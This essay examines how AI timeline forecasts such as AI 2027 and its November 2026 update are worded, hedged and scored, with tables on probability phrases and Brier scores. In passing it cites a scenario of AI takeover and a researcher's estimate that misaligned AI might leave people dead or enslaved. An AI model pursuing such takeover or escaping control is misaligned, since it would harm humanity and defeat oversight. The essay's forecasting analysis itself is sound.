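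Forecasts should also take account of evidence for later dates. Tadepalli, who calls people's reactions to the METR report "suspiciously asymmetric", points out that Google DeepMind's latest public models have caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If AI assistance were now the main driver of progress, the companies with the best internal models should have pulled further ahead. Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind may still be behind internally, so this is only weak evidence for later dates. Someone who moves their dates much earlier in response to a doubling in the pace of progress should have been ready to move them somewhat later if METR had found that progress was only 1.2 times as fast as before.

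### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

The title of *AI 2027* named the year Kokotajlo considered most likely for AGI. His median at the time was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 until two months before publication, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

Some readers objected to setting the scenario in the most likely year. One said on the EA Forum that this felt "a bit disingenuous", and worried that if 2027 passed quietly, the public would decide that these people are always wrong. That reader would have preferred a year between 2028 and 2030, which would also have kept the scenario relevant for longer.

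The team's method also made the scenario fast. At each point they asked what was most likely to happen next, wrote that down, and continued from there. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series in which researchers speak only for themselves, compares this to planning a building project as if every step will go as expected, when something usually goes wrong. A war, a new tariff or a scandal at a leading company can delay AI by more than a lucky breakthrough can speed it up.

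Suppose a project has three steps, and each has a 50% chance of taking 4 months, a 30% chance of taking 8 and a 20% chance of taking 16. If every step takes its most likely time, the project lasts 12 months, but the chance of finishing that quickly is only 0.5³, or 12.5%. The most likely total is 16 months and the median is 24. A story in which each step takes its most likely time can therefore be faster than the most likely outcome, so forecasters shouldn't assume that a date taken from such a story is the mode without checking.

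The AI 2027 team wrote a detailed scenario partly because vague claims are hard to test. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that people often said some kind of AI takeover could happen but didn't work through what it would look like, and the team wanted to fill that gap. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in the scenario that a concrete account could depict only one of many possible futures, but would let people judge years later who had been right. The scenario's numbers for 2025 have already proved specific enough to grade.

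One co-author also defended the choice of year on the EA Forum, arguing that a scenario can reasonably use any date between about the 15th and 85th percentile of the writer's forecast, as long as the writer is open about it. The scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, and moving a nearly finished draft by a year would have taken a lot of work. Another commenter thought it could be prudent to warn people about a serious risk that might arrive much sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't.

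These are good reasons for writing the scenario, but they don't show that the year belonged in the title. The team considered other names and held a survey to choose one. Kokotajlo originally favoured "What 2027 Looks Like", after "What 2026 Looks Like", the 2021 blog post that made his reputation as a forecaster. The option without a year was "What Superintelligence Looks Like", and even that came with the web address superintelligence2027.com.

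In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model with later dates. As the critics had feared, several newspaper articles in early 2026 implied that the team had been confident about 2027 and had now backed down. Some also compared the old mode with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 was December 2030. That was about two and a half years later than his previous median of mid-2028, but about three and a half years later than the old mode of mid-2027.

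The AI Futures Project replied that it had never been confident in 2027 and had stressed its uncertainty several times in the scenario. That is true, but few people who hear a title read the footnotes. The MIRI writer predicted in 2025 that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, and wished the team had warned of this more prominently. On launch day, the post *Introducing AI 2027* described the scenario as roughly 80th percentile in speed. If the subtitle had included that description, readers would have known to expect something slower.

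### "Will Happen in 2027 After All"

Lifland and colleagues titled their update of 10 November 2026 "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The words "after all" suggest that the group had predicted 2027 all along, although the group had denied this in January.

The forecasts below the headline are more careful: if nobody deliberately slows development down much, a SAR is "likely" in 2027 and TED-AI has a 35–65% chance before 2028. Suppose there is also a 25% chance of a deliberate slowdown long enough to push TED-AI past that date. (This figure is invented.) The overall chance is then

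0.75 × 35% = 26% to 0.75 × 65% = 49%,

which is below even at both ends.

The headline is easier to defend if "the intelligence explosion" means only its start, since the group thinks a SAR is likely in 2027. "Looks like" is also a hedge. But a reader has to know the group's milestones to understand that the headline means only the start, and "will happen" is still stronger than "likely".

Readers of the update simplified it further. Tadepalli quotes the 35–65% range correctly but then summarises it as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027. Half of that range is below 50%, and TED-AI comes before superintelligence in the group's list of milestones. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, wrote that according to the group, "superintelligence is coming" and a SAR will occur in 2027 "on our current path", which keeps the condition but omits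 the word "likely".

Wennerberg complains that the warnings aren't blunt enough. He thinks the update and a long post about it by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris obscure an existential threat with dry qualifiers, while protesters who claim on their posters that AI will kill everyone at least make their point clearly.

He is right that a warning can be too hedged to notice. But the sentence he quotes from Shlegeris makes clear what might happen, by when and how likely it is. It gives a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year, problems with misaligned AI will stop people from going about their lives normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of related disasters such as wars. The main trouble is that the sentence comes in the middle of a long post.

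An accurate headline doesn't have to be much longer. "AI Likely to Take Over AI Research in 2027, Barring a Slowdown" is one word longer than the group's title. Four days earlier, Cotra wrote an alarming subtitle about superintelligence within a year, but she also qualified it, starting with "If acceleration compounds" and calling the extrapolation naive.

### What people hear in "likely" and "cannot rule out"

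A reader of the AI Futures Project's clarification suggested that the project use probability words more consistently, and pointed to the "words of estimative probability" that intelligence analysts have developed. The phrase comes from *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) by Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates. Kent recalls a 1951 report in which his office called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent said his own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

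Ordinary readers differ just as much. In *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018), Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked about 1,700 people to put numbers on such phrases, and the answers for "real possibility" again ranged from roughly 20% to 80%. Shlegeris wrote of "a very real possibility", so without the 20% in brackets his readers would have had very little idea what probability he meant.

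Intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) try to solve this problem by giving each phrase an official range.

| Phrase | US intelligence agencies | UK intelligence agencies | IPCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 25–35% | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, or about as likely as not | 45–55% | | 33–66% |
| Realistic possibility | | 40–50% | |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–75% | 66–100% |
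| Very likely, or highly likely | 80–95% | 80–90% | 90–100% |
| Almost certain, or virtually certain | 95–99% | 95–100% | 99–100% |

On the group's own figures, TED-AI before 2028 is almost exactly "about as likely as not" by the IPCC's scale. A SAR described as "likely" in 2027 could have a 55% chance on the American scale, but needs at least 66% on the IPCC's. The scales can also clash with ordinary usage. Mowshowitz calls it "a realistic possibility, although unlikely" that humanity will lose control over its future during 2027. That is good English, but a British intelligence analyst would find it contradictory, because the British scale gives "realistic possibility" and "unlikely" separate ranges.

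An official scale is of limited help because people don't adopt it. Budescu, Por, Broomell and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, showed sentences from IPCC reports to people in 24 countries. On average, readers took phrases such as "very likely" and "very unlikely" to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers next to the words brought their interpretations closer to the official ones.

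Words also push people towards a decision in a way that numbers don't. In experiments by Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun (1999), most people recommended a medical treatment if there was "some possibility" that it would help, but far fewer did if its success was described as "quite uncertain", even though people understood both phrases to mean a chance of about 30%. Similarly, a speaker who thinks there is a 10% chance of a fast take-off can say "we can't rule it out" to sound worried or "it's unlikely" to sound calm.

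According to the language guide in the 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, analysts write "we cannot rule out" about an unlikely or remote event whose consequences are serious enough to deserve a mention. That is a sensible convention, but a listener who doesn't know it may think the event is more likely than the analyst meant. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, found that people tend to use "can" for the most extreme outcome in a range, while listeners think that what "can" happen is fairly probable. Someone who says that superintelligence "could" arrive by 2028 may mean that 2028 is the early end of their range, and their audience may take it as the forecast.

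Ord once suggested telling people that leading forecasters "can't rule out" transformative AI by the end of the 2020s and consider it likely by 2040. This is much better than naming a single year, because it shows how confidence differs between the two dates. Adding a probability for each date would be better still, such as "about 20%" for the first and "about 60%" for the second, though these numbers are only placeholders.

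### A fuller form of statement

Take the claim "AGI could be here by 2028". It would be compatible with almost anything that happens. Here is the same claim in a form that someone could use and later check, with invented numbers:

> I think there is a 15% chance that by the end of 2028 some company will have an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. That allows for a one-in-four chance that companies or governments slow development enough to delay this past 2028. Without such a slowdown, I'd say 20%. My 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles for when such an AI arrives are 2028, 2031, 2037, 2055 and after 2100. These numbers take account of other forecasters' views. My own reasoning alone would give 25% by the end of 2028. By the middle of 2027, we should know whether other leading companies have also doubled their pace. If they have, I'll go up to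 about 25%, and if they haven't, down to about 5%.

In conversation, a speaker can leave out most of this and keep the most useful part: "about a one in seven chance by the end of 2028, and as likely as not by 2037."

The hardest part of stating a timeline is defining the milestone. Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain top, which is easy to see from the valley but has no clear edge as you climb through it. A precise definition, such as AI that can replace people in 99% of remote jobs, is easier to check. But the forecast may then depend on the last 1%, which might include jobs that the law reserves for people. Those jobs hardly matter to someone preparing for AI that could take over the world. The best compromise is probably to forecast the event that matters and add a concrete test for it, as the AI Futures Project does for TED-AI.

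Redwood Research had to supply most of these parts itself when it examined Anthropic's prediction in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Anthropic had written that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, and had described what such an AI could do, but "expect" could mean 51% or 95%. Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, then tries to restate it precisely enough that events could prove it true or false. It also asks for intermediate predictions, so that people can tell before the final date whether the forecast is on track.

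Giving three to five percentiles is a simple way to show the shape of a broad timeline. A reader of Ord's essay noted that American universities already publish the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of their students' test scores, and nobody thinks this is too hard for school pupils and their parents to understand. Another reader disagreed, guessing that three numbers would confuse over 90% of people more than two would. That is a reason to keep the spoken version short, but a published forecast can include all five.

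A forecaster should also say whose view a number represents. In January 2026, Lifland's own median was about a year and a half later than his model's for the Automated Coder and about a year and a half earlier for TED-AI. The AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers mistook the dates on its website, which came from the model with Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's opinion.

Deferring to other people causes a similar confusion, because readers may count one person's opinion twice. Suppose A's own reasoning gives 60% and B's gives 10%, so their average is 35%. B then moves halfway towards A and publishes only the resulting 35%. A reader who averages the two published numbers gets 47.5%, which gives A's reasoning three times the weight of B's. For this reason, one forecaster who replied to Ord's essay usually states numbers close to their own view before deferring. Publishing the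 numbers from both before and after deferring avoids the problem.

People most often omit the last part of the statement, which is what would change it. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed that people worried about AI should agree in advance to rethink their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation "feels basically like it does today". Valentine expected them to decide instead that timelines were a little longer than they had thought, but that AGI was still just around the corner. Such a commitment is a good way to avoid endlessly postponing the date, but it needs a clearer test, because Valentine admits to not knowing how to define "basically like it does today".

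The revised estimates that a forecaster commits to, weighted by how likely each is, must also average to the current estimate. In the model statement, the current 15% is midway between 25% and 5%, so the forecaster must consider the two outcomes about equally likely. Anyone who expects the coming evidence to raise their estimate on average should raise it now.

### Scoring the forecast afterwards

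The Brier score is a common way to score a forecast. It is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose forecaster A gives an event a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and forecaster B gives it 10%.

| Outcome | A's penalty | B's penalty | How far the outcome favours one of them |
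| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The event happens by the end of 2027 | 0.16 | 0.81 | A, by 6 to 1 (60% ÷ 10%) |
| It doesn't happen | 0.36 | 0.01 | B, by 2.25 to 1 (90% ÷ 40%) |

The Brier score rewards honesty. If A believes 60%, A should expect an average penalty of 0.24 for reporting 60%. Reporting 95% to get people's attention raises the penalty to 0.36, and reporting 10% to seem respectable raises it to 0.49.

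Neither outcome in the table would settle who is the better forecaster. Someone who trusted A and B equally beforehand should be 69% confident in B if 2027 passes without the event, and 86% confident in A if the event happens. If they had initially trusted B four times as much as A, the event would leave them only 60% confident in A. A 2027 without the event therefore wouldn't refute everyone who gave it a 60% chance, but they should count it as real evidence against them, since it favors B over A by 2.25 to 1.

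When two forecasts are close together, the outcome gives almost no evidence about which was better. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and Lifland and colleagues consider it likely. If these views correspond to 45% and 60%, the arrival of a SAR would favour Lifland and colleagues by 1.33 to 1, and its absence would favour Mowshowitz by about 1.38 to 1. The two forecasts are much closer than the headline on the November update suggests.

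More questions would help. If A gave 60% and B gave 10% to each of four unrelated events, and none happened, the evidence would favour B by 2.25⁴, or about 26 to 1. Questions about AI progress are rarely unrelated, though, because one slowdown would affect all of them. A and B also have to answer the questions differently. In Epoch AI's analysis of the 2025 survey, respondents who expected AI to match humans at every task before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, so benchmark results can help to decide between the two groups. They are much less useful for deciding between people who predict the same scores but disagree about what the scores mean.

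Conditional forecasts are even harder to score. If companies agree to a long pause in 2027, nobody can score a forecast that assumed no deliberate slowdown. That is fair if the forecaster defined a slowdown in advance. Otherwise, if 2027 passes without a take-off, the forecaster could point to any delayed model or new safety rule and claim that the condition had failed. Publishing a second probability that allows for a slowdown, as in the model statement, solves most of this problem because that forecast can be scored whatever happens.
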